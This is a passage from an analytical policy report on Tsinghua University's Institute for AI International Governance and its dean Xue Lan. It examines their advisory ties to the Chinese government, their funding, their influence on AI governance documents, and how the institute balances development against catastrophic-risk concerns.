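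Xue's own posts are more distinctive. Schwarzman College's Chinese biography describes him as a State Council counsellor, an outside adviser to the cabinet, and as head of the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the science ministry. It gives no start date for either post. Xue was not among the 11 new counsellors who received certificates from the premier in August 2020, according to the State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020), so he must have received the title on another occasion. A conference biography in Caixin's *财新亚洲愿景论坛2024* already mentions it. He was leading the expert committee by June 2020, when Dou's *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (2020) reported his remarks as its director. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) still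 describes him as its chair.

He also sat on an earlier government committee on AI strategy, which first met in November 2017. One member said its job was to guide the government on AI, particularly on developing the industry. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* found Chinese media reports of only one other event that the whole committee attended. Membership may therefore have involved little work, or the committee may have worked out of public view.

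Not all of his government posts concern AI. In 2024 the Gansu provincial government appointed him to an advisory committee alongside specialists in energy, ecology and rural development. Officials seem to value him as a general adviser on public policy, which probably makes them more willing to listen to him on AI.

The institute has other links to officials through former diplomats such as Xiao Qian and Fu Ying, its first honorary dean. Asia Society still lists Fu as honorary dean, although I-AIIG's leadership page no longer does. Other former diplomats, such as Cui Tiankai, have spoken at the institute's forums. Former officials know whom to contact in government, but they can't make commitments on its behalf.

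Tsinghua's access to senior officials does not always come through the institute. In October 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's most senior leaders, discussed AI governance with a group of Tsinghua advisers that included Tim Cook. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), they were on the board of the university's business school, not I-AIIG's.

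### Who pays for its work?

The institute's income is harder to trace than its contacts. An older menu on its Chinese site, which lists Forums only up to 2023, has separate headings for government projects, company projects and research the institute chose itself. A later menu, which includes the 2025 Forum, has no project headings but keeps the "strategic cooperation and development committee". Another version has neither the project headings nor the committee. The English menu still had a general "Projects" heading in May 2026.

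The removal of the project headings doesn't prove anything about the institute's funding, because a site redesign could also explain it. None of the menus lists clients or amounts, so they don't show whether the government pays for a small part of the work or most of it.

Knowing who pays for I-AIIG's research would help readers interpret it. A ministry that commissions a study of a draft rule gives the researchers a direct way to change the rule, but it may also choose the questions and decide whether anyone else sees the findings. I-AIIG recommends giving industry a larger role in making rules, so readers would want to know whether any companies that would benefit are paying for that advice.

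### From a committee's principles to national policy

The expert committee is the best-documented route from Xue's circle to government policy. On 17 June 2019 it published eight principles for AI under its Chinese name, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019). In *China Daily*, Zhang (2019) presented them as a framework for scientists and lawmakers in *New principles in place for future AI growth*.

On privacy, the committee's principles called for limits at every stage from collecting personal data to using it, and a way for people to withdraw their consent. On responsibility, the committee wanted developers and users to know what they would be accountable for, and the public to hear about possible risks. It also opposed monopolies over data and platforms.

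Under the heading "safe and controllable", the committee asked developers to make AI more transparent, reliable and resistant to interference, so that people could eventually audit it and trace what it did. It also wanted China to be able to evaluate the safety of AI systems.

Under the principle of agile governance, the committee called for dealing with risks promptly as they appear and for continuing research into the potential risks of "more advanced" AI in the future. The call for research partly answers the objection that agile governance only suits mistakes that a regulator can notice and fix, but the committee proposed no limits on those future risks.

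The committee signed the text collectively, so it doesn't show which ideas were Xue's. Zeng Yi, who has long warned about extreme risks, is also a member. I-AIIG had no role in the principles because it didn't exist yet.

A year after publication, Dou reported that Xue thought the principles were having an effect. Xue said more AI companies had released internal policies based on them, but companies needed to do more, especially on privacy. Xue was judging the work of the committee he headed, and a company can adopt an internal policy without changing its products.

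In 2021 the committee published a set of ethical norms, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Singer and colleagues regard this as the first significant appearance of concern about catastrophic risk in Chinese policy. The committee's 2019 request for research on advanced AI was an earlier sign of the same concern, but in the norms it called for a result, not just research. The norms didn't specify how developers should keep AI under human control or who would check.

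I-AIIG existed by then and may have contributed. Asia Society says the institute supported the expert committee, citing the institute's own pages, but doesn't say what that support involved.

The table shows what happened to the committee's ideas afterwards.

| Date | Document | Who was responsible | Connection to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Governance principles | Expert committee | Its own text |
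| 2021 | Ethical norms | Expert committee | Its own text |
| 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | Some of its language shows the influence of the science ministry's expert committees |
| 2025 | Regulation on ethics reviews | Industry ministry in the lead | The science ministry, which the committee advises, led the early push for reviews |
| 2026 | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 governments | "People-centered" wording comes from the 2023 initiative |

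Sheehan made the judgements about 2023 and 2025 in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which he wrote after the May 2026 summit between Xi and Trump. Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity* links the 2023 initiative to the new organisation and notes that no major Western economy joined.

If both are right, a group of scholars has influenced how China describes AI governance to the world, and some of the group's wording may have ended up in a treaty. Its influence on binding rules is less clear. The committee's closest connection is to the science ministry, whose early approach Sheehan describes as "soft law". Sheehan says the ministry has been less involved in domestic regulation since a reorganisation in 2023. The main author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

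Concern about extreme risk has since reached the CAC's part of the government, though how it got there is less clear. In September 2025 a standards committee and a cybersecurity body, both under the CAC, issued a framework of AI risks that includes loss of human control. Sheehan reports that the framework now guides new technical standards. These standards are probably closer to practical requirements than anything the expert committee wrote, but neither Sheehan nor Asia Society credits I-AIIG with a part in them.

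Ideas also come from the government. According to Fu Ying, when Xue's committee called for "safe and controllable" AI, it was developing a position from the government's 2017 plan.

### Has it influenced China's leaders?

Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that a recent speech by Xi Jinping suggested that the experts around CnAISDA, including Xue, "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking. That April, the Politburo had held only its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Two months before the session, CnAISDA had asked for early warning of dangerous systems.

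The timing is consistent with Xue's influence, and the Politburo's remedies match his work on crisis management. But almost any government would propose warnings and emergency plans for a new danger. Singer and colleagues describe the group as a minority within Chinese AI policy, say that its exact relationship with the government is unclear, and think that the leadership's immediate priority has been economic growth.

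The creation of CnAISDA is better evidence of influence. According to Sheehan, Chinese experts who cared about safety pressed the government to form an AI safety institute after foreign contacts said China would need one to be considered for the new international network. The experts got at least part of what they wanted, though officials may have cared more about being invited to the network than about the experts' warnings.

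Some claims of influence go too far. In 2024 Xue and other scholars called for safety "brakes" in *Science*. In August 2026 the business news outlet Yicai wrote that this consensus was now passing into policy, citing the agreement between China and the United States to hold official talks on AI. Asia Society, however, traces those talks to trade negotiations led on the American side by the treasury secretary. The scholars may have made the subject easier to raise, but Yicai's article gives no evidence that they caused the agreement.

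Asia Society makes a more modest and more plausible claim about the institute. It says China's foreign ministry "depends heavily" on outside experts and think tanks, including I-AIIG, because it lacks its own technical staff. This fits what the institute does at the UN, although Asia Society gives no example of advice that the ministry took. By the same account, the ministry can state broad principles abroad but lacks the rank and budget to direct the bodies that run AI policy at home, so even great influence over Chinese diplomats might not give the institute much influence over Chinese developers.

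### Do the scholars shape policy or repeat it?

A sceptic can point to many examples of Xue appearing as a spokesman for official policy. In April 2026 the *People's Daily* interviewed him, as head of I-AIIG, and two other professors about global AI governance for a column on studying Xi Jinping Thought. In November, after Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen, 21st Century Business Herald interviewed him under a slogan about the certainty China brings to the region. His October essay praised Xi's proposals at length.

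He may still have ideas of his own despite these appearances. A Chinese scholar who wants officials to listen has good reason to publish where they read and to present a proposal as a way to carry out the leadership's existing decisions. Singer and colleagues note that academics are often the main conduits for policy ideas in China. An adviser who works this way will sound much like a mouthpiece in public, whether or not he is changing anyone's mind in private.

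Xue's joint statements with foreign scientists, which call for binding limits on dangerous AI, are harder for the sceptic to explain. Chinese policy still lacked such limits in November 2025, so he can't have been repeating an official position. But the lack of limits also counts against any claim that he has much power over binding rules.

Shared vocabulary is poor evidence for either side, as the phrase "public good" shows. Singer and colleagues identify Xue as the lead drafter of the 2024 report that described AI *safety* as a global public good. A year later, the foreign ministry called AI itself an "international public good", and the headline of Xue's November interview used the term for AI *governance*. Xue's report was about paying for safety tools, while the ministry mostly argued for sharing the technology, so if it borrowed the phrase from him, it left out most of the reasoning.

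The institute's influence is easier to trace through a distinctive idea than through a slogan. Agile governance is a fairly good candidate, because Xue's committee took it from abroad in 2019 and the government's 2017 plan can't be its source. China's latest five-year plan supports regulatory sandboxes, a tool I-AIIG favours, but sandboxes have many other supporters, so the idea may not have come from Xue.

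The most direct evidence of influence would be drafts of a regulation with the experts' comments attached, which would show whether officials had accepted a change they didn't originally want. Ministries have little reason to publish such papers, but former officials might describe the process, as some of the people Sheehan spoke to did for CnAISDA.

Xue's October proposal that the World AI Cooperation Organization set up early working groups on extreme risks will be a useful test of his influence. If it creates those groups, the case for his influence will be stronger, unless officials had already planned them and he was preparing the public. If it concentrates on training and shared computing power instead, he will probably have lost the argument.

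It will also matter whether companies change their behaviour. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul international safety commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy. If Chinese companies keep ignoring such promises, persuading the government to encourage them will have made little difference. Even if compliance improves, that wouldn't prove Xue's circle was responsible.

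The evidence so far suggests that Xue and his colleagues have some influence over how China talks about AI risk, and perhaps over which risks its leaders consider. There is much less evidence that they have influenced binding rules. Most of the influence seems to be Xue's own. He was advising the government on AI before the institute existed, and the outside studies usually credit him or a wider circle of experts rather than I-AIIG.

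### Is it a good partner for foreigners?

In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an October 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Elmgren and Guest recommended I-AIIG only for international cooperation. They also suggested four government-linked bodies: a think tank under the industry ministry for testing models, a national committee for standards, the Shanghai AI Lab for technical research and international cooperation, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for international cooperation alone.

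That advice made sense because I-AIIG studies policy and had little technical work to offer. It is now a little out of date, and in August 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy added a note pointing readers to CnAISDA.

For the planned official talks, Sheehan recommends government bodies as lead counterparts: the CAC for testing frontier models, the economic planning agency for general AI policy, and the foreign ministry for international governance. He doesn't propose I-AIIG as a lead counterpart on any subject, though he says Xue and Yao play significant roles in Chinese AI testing and policy. He sees it as a general problem that the Chinese people who are best at talking to Americans often lack real power, while those with power often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to deal with them.

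I-AIIG clearly has more contacts than power. Asia Society describes a similar gap between expertise and authority in both China and the United States. It notes that none of the leading experts around CnAISDA can formally negotiate for China, but still urges Americans to seek them out as the most likely source of the technical knowledge and trust that official talks will need. I-AIIG can contribute more to trust than to technical knowledge.

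The institute's closeness to the government is part of its value to foreigners. A fully independent Chinese scholar might speak more freely, but would be less able to take a proposal to officials or explain why they might reject it. A foreign government could sensibly use the institute to try out an idea, such as a system for reporting AI accidents, before raising it officially. But a warm reception there wouldn't show that Beijing agrees. That would take an answer from a ministry or, for anything that restricts Chinese developers, probably from the Cyberspace Administration of China or someone above it.

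## Does it put development, ethics, security or catastrophic risk first?

I-AIIG puts development first in most of what it produces. Catastrophic risk gets less space but comes up often in the institute's meetings. Ethics appears mainly in teaching and exchanges, and the institute leaves military AI to CISS. A rough count supports this, though it can't show which work matters most.

### A rough tally

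The table sorts the institute's work under four headings. Development covers the spread and economic use of AI, including capacity-building for poorer countries. Ethics covers values, responsibility and human oversight in ordinary uses. Security covers military AI and other threats from states or attackers, short of catastrophe. Catastrophic risk covers loss of control and very large-scale misuse, so most work on the safety of frontier AI goes there. Each item counts once, under the most specific subject in its title or in I-AIIG's description. Items about several of these subjects, or about governance in general, go in the last column.

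| What the tally counts | Development | Ethics | Security | Catastrophic risk | General or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 research areas | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 English reports, 2021 to 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 Forum themes, 2020 to 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 24 events in the news, autumn 2025 to September 2026 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Four of the nine areas that I-AIIG lists count as development: capacity-building, AI industries, industrial innovation and autonomous driving. The reports are the COVID-19 study, a 2022 white paper from a dialogue called RICH Future, and the two reports of November 2025. I-AIIG lists the white paper beside the COVID-19 study. Write-ups of the Forum don't count as reports, because the Forum has its own row. The news row counts each event once, even if the institute posted two articles about it, and the row may not include everything the institute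 did that year.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Research on autonomous driving is largely about safety and liability, but I-AIIG files it under industry, so it is counted there in this tally. The side event that I-AIIG co-hosted at the UN in July 2026 is counted as general, but it had "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" in its title and could also go under catastrophic risk. Moving the Geneva driving session out of development and the UN event into catastrophic risk would tie the two headings at six events each.

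So development has no clear lead in the news. It leads in the research areas, by three to one even without autonomous driving. It also leads in the reports, though catastrophic risk would have one report, the 2023 draft on frontier safety practices, if the row included Chinese texts. The Forum themes are too broad to show much. For example, the 2023 theme did not indicate that the Forum would include a long session on frontier AI.

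All five events on catastrophic risk involved foreigners, but so did most of the events in the institute's English news, whatever the subject. The five events are therefore only weak evidence that the institute raises catastrophic risk mainly for foreigners' benefit.

### What counting can't show

A short answer at a public meeting may matter more than a book, although each counts as one item. On Capitol Hill, according to I-AIIG, Xue told Senator Sanders that "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He suggested that China and the United States work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. This answer may matter more because a senator heard it in person, while few people in Washington will read a Chinese book about AI in banking.

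The influence of private briefings is even harder to judge. I-AIIG (2025) reported that in July 2025 Xue, Liang and colleagues presented their latest research to diplomats at China's mission to the UN in Geneva. Such a briefing could do more to advance an idea than a long report, or it could be just a courtesy call.

The subject of a meeting also depends on who attends. On 4 December 2025 Xue chaired a discussion with the UK National Committee on China that included the risks of frontier models, according to I-AIIG (2025). Six days later, according to I-AIIG (2025), Liang received diplomats from New Zealand and told them about China's approach to innovation and industrial applications. The New Zealand group included a counsellor for trade and the economy, so the visitors may have influenced the subject as much as Liang did.

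### Books, competitions and an "enabler"

The institute's most ambitious publishing project is its series of books on how Chinese organisations use AI. When Liang presented it at WAIC in July 2026, the series covered education, finance, government services and transport. I-AIIG reported that five more volumes were forthcoming, on logistics, telecommunications, culture and tourism, energy, and the creative industries.

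According to I-AIIG, the finance and public services volumes share a five-part framework that covers the uses of AI, the technical architecture, the data, the surrounding industry, and ways to put the technology into practice. The finance book has ten case studies and the public services book has eleven. None of the five parts is devoted to risk, regulation or ethics, though the case studies may deal with all three. The volume on cars is meant to help officials, companies and researchers find practical directions, speed up innovation and address "emerging challenges".

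These books could still help a regulator. Xue wants governments to match their rules to the characteristics of each industry, which requires finding out what banks and ministries do with AI. But the books would probably be at least as useful to a bank deciding what to buy.

The institute's work with young people has a similar emphasis. I-AIIG's *Talent Cultivation* page lists bootcamps in 2021 and 2022 and a competition in 2025, all about using AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. At the 2026 WAIC forum, the organisers announced another competition, which UNU runs with the Nordic Innovation Center and I-AIIG, the only academic partner. Entrants propose uses of AI in education, social innovation and sustainable development, particularly for the least developed countries. I-AIIG lists no equivalent programme for students who want to study how models fail.

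In a remark that I-AIIG chose for its home page, Liang called AI an "enabler" of existing industries, such as health care, energy and agriculture, and said that "the first priority" was to put it to beneficial use. He was describing China, not his institute. According to I-AIIG, he was the Chinese expert in a working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency" at the AI summit in India in February 2026.

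The two vice deans also emphasize development when they introduce the institute to visitors. In February 2025, Xiao told a group of young British diplomats that it was committed to "fostering healthy AI development" (I-AIIG, 2025). Two months later, Liang told Iranian academics much the same (I-AIIG, 2025). The word "healthy" could include safety, but the stated aim is still development.

### Is unequal access an ethical problem?

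The UNU Hub is the institute's largest commitment to ethics, at least in name, but United Nations University's full name for it ends in "Development".

Most of the institute's other ethics work in the past year was teaching and exchange. Liang lectured on the subject in August 2026. That summer, one delegation from the institute visited an AI ethics institute in Munich, and another visited the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. According to I-AIIG (2026), the Berlin hosts presented "Human in the Loop", a project on how to build meaningful human oversight into every stage of an AI system's life.

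The tally may undercount ethics. It counts capacity-building as development because the aim is to spread the technology, but someone who thinks it unjust for a few rich countries to control AI could reasonably count it as ethics. The 2025 Forum, with its question "Who Builds, Who Benefits?", and a UNU conference in Macau about an "equitable digital future" would then move to ethics, which would overtake development in the news row by six events to five.

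Xue seems to feel strongly about the moral side of this, since unequal access was the only prospect he called "frightening" on Capitol Hill. The books on finance and cars would count as development either way.

### Who works on security?

None of the institute's nine research areas is about military AI. At Tsinghua, CISS handles that subject, which was the focus of three events it held in nine months, in addition to its long-running talks with Brookings.

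In October 2025, more than thirty experts from nine countries, including Russia, Israel and Pakistan, discussed AI in armed conflict and confidence-building measures, the steps rivals take to make accidental war less likely (CISS, 2025). In January, researchers from China's National Defense University joined a forum that covered the militarisation of AI (CISS, 2026). The third event, in July, included the Academy of Military Sciences and the UN's disarmament research institute. Its legal questions included whether autonomous weapons fall under "Article 36 reviews", the checks that a treaty requires states to make on the legality of a new weapon, and what meaningful human control would require in practice (CISS, 2026).

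Xiao Qian and Chen Qi, who belong to both centres, chaired parts of the July event for CISS. People from I-AIIG therefore do work on military AI, but under another centre's name, so the zeros in the tally understate their interest. The arrangement makes sense because CISS has the contacts. It may also help I-AIIG work with foreign universities, since one that would happily co-host an event on AI ethics might hesitate if military researchers were coming.

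Tsinghua, which AI Frontiers describes as a top producer of safety-related research, does its technical safety work outside I-AIIG, much of it around the computer scientist Andrew Yao. At CnAISDA's private discussion on frontier safety in July 2026, Yao grouped the dangers of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably meaning that people lose the ability to think for themselves. Xu Wei, his deputy at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, spoke about safety benchmarks. According to I-AIIG, its dean, Xue, spoke instead about assessing countries' AI capabilities, the subject of the index he had presented that morning.

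The College of AI, which Yao also leads, works on the safety of large models too. It highlights a paper on moving beyond "shallow alignment" that its researchers presented in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In July 2026 Tsinghua University announced the launch of the Qingzhi (清智) AI Safety (or Security) Hub, together with an international academic symposium. It is unclear how the hub will divide work with Yao's institute or I-AIIG.

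### Did concern about catastrophe spread?

In its first two years I-AIIG wrote mostly about cooperation and using AI against COVID-19. Catastrophic risk became prominent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and in July 2024 the institute held a forum on frontier AI in Shanghai. By 2025 extreme risks were at the top of its public list of research areas. Four of the five events on catastrophic risk in the tally took place in 2026.

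The growth wasn't steady. CnAISDA's debut event in Paris in February 2025 had the theme "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). That was an odd choice for the launch of a safety body, though it suited a summit that had moved away from safety. The Forum also gave frontier safety less time in 2025 than in 2023.

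Xue is at least no longer the only person at the institute who engages with extreme risks. In March 2026 both vice deans met the Safe AI Forum, a group that works on these risks, and in July Liang moderated the panel on frontier safety at the institute's closed meeting in Geneva. But hosting a discussion takes less expertise than doing the research. At the March meeting, the visitors presented designs for international agreements on extreme risks and ways to verify compliance (I-AIIG, 2026). The Tsinghua presentation, by Chen Tianhao of the public policy school, covered rules for AI that imitates humans.

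The warnings on the institute's home page also come from outside its staff. In May 2026 the page featured an article and a podcast in which Stuart Russell discussed superintelligence and the risk of extinction, and in October I-AIIG featured a piece by him on the AI arms race. I-AIIG now talks about catastrophe much more than it did in 2021, but it still relies on a few people for most of the thinking on the subject.

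### A development institute with worried leaders?

If Xue retired and the academic committee dissolved, I-AIIG would lose most of its reputation on catastrophic risk, but its books, competitions and studies of driving and government services could all continue. This is the best argument for seeing it as a development institute whose leaders happen to worry about catastrophic risk. That would also make it fairly typical, since AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety comes second to development and growth in China's policy at home and abroad.

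The meetings are harder to explain this way, because Xue could worry about loss of control without putting the institute's name and staff behind a meeting on frontier AI in Geneva. The leaders' concern has at least changed what the institute works on.

### Or a safety voice in the language of development?

An adviser who wants limits on dangerous AI has to persuade a government that wants growth and, at the UN, countries that mostly want access. He will probably get further if he begins with what they want, so he may have to talk about development to get a hearing.

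Xue's October 2026 essay is the best evidence for this view. He suggests two starting points for the new World AI Cooperation Organization. One is for countries to accept each other's safety tests, which he recommends partly because it is less politically sensitive than other subjects. The other is his training programme in open models, which would attract members who would then join the safety work too. He also calls safety the "precondition" of development.

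The theory that the institute uses development to carry a message about safety is hard to disprove if every text about growth counts as camouflage. A fairer test is to look for safety inside the development work. The application books would be a good place to ask companies to test their systems, but none of the five parts of the framework is about testing. The capacity index defines capacity as the ability to create value. The institute also wouldn't need a volume on culture and tourism to be heard on loss of control. The theory fits some of Xue's own writing much better than it fits the institute.

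### Or are the two inseparable?

The institute's leaders would probably reject the choice. Xiao writes that global governance should not force countries to choose "between security and development". Liang has said that China gives the two equal emphasis, according to CAST, the national association of Chinese science societies.

There is a good argument for pursuing development and safety together. A country with no engineers or computing power of its own can't check the models it imports, so capacity-building can make it safer. A serious accident could also put people off useful AI for years. I-AIIG often combines the two aims in its work. In Geneva, it followed the panel on frontier safety with one on inclusion, which covered capacity-building and countries' wish to control their own AI. The capacity index also combines development and governance.

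In his October essay, Xue also suggests how to divide the work. The UN would concentrate on capacity-building. Standards bodies and research institutes would handle technical matters such as safety tests, and the major powers would deal with the most sensitive subjects directly or in small groups. If he is right, an institute that works so much through the UN will naturally spend much of its time on development.

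However, "equal emphasis" is also the Chinese government's position, so the institute risks nothing by repeating it. It also doesn't settle which goal should come first when the two conflict, and Xue knows that they do. In the same essay he notes that the European Union agreed to postpone some duties under its AI Act until the end of 2027, and concludes that most economies retreat from ambitious regulation when it threatens their competitiveness. He means this as a criticism of Europe, but China faces the same pressure.

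The leaders' belief that safety and development belong together is probably sincere, and it describes what they say better than either of the other interpretations. But the institute's work looks more like that of a development institute with worried leaders. A case in which safety required China to give something up could change that judgement. Suppose a popular Chinese open model failed a test of whether it would help people make biological weapons, and its developer wanted to release it anyway. If I-AIIG publicly supported a delay, it would be much harder to argue that development comes first.
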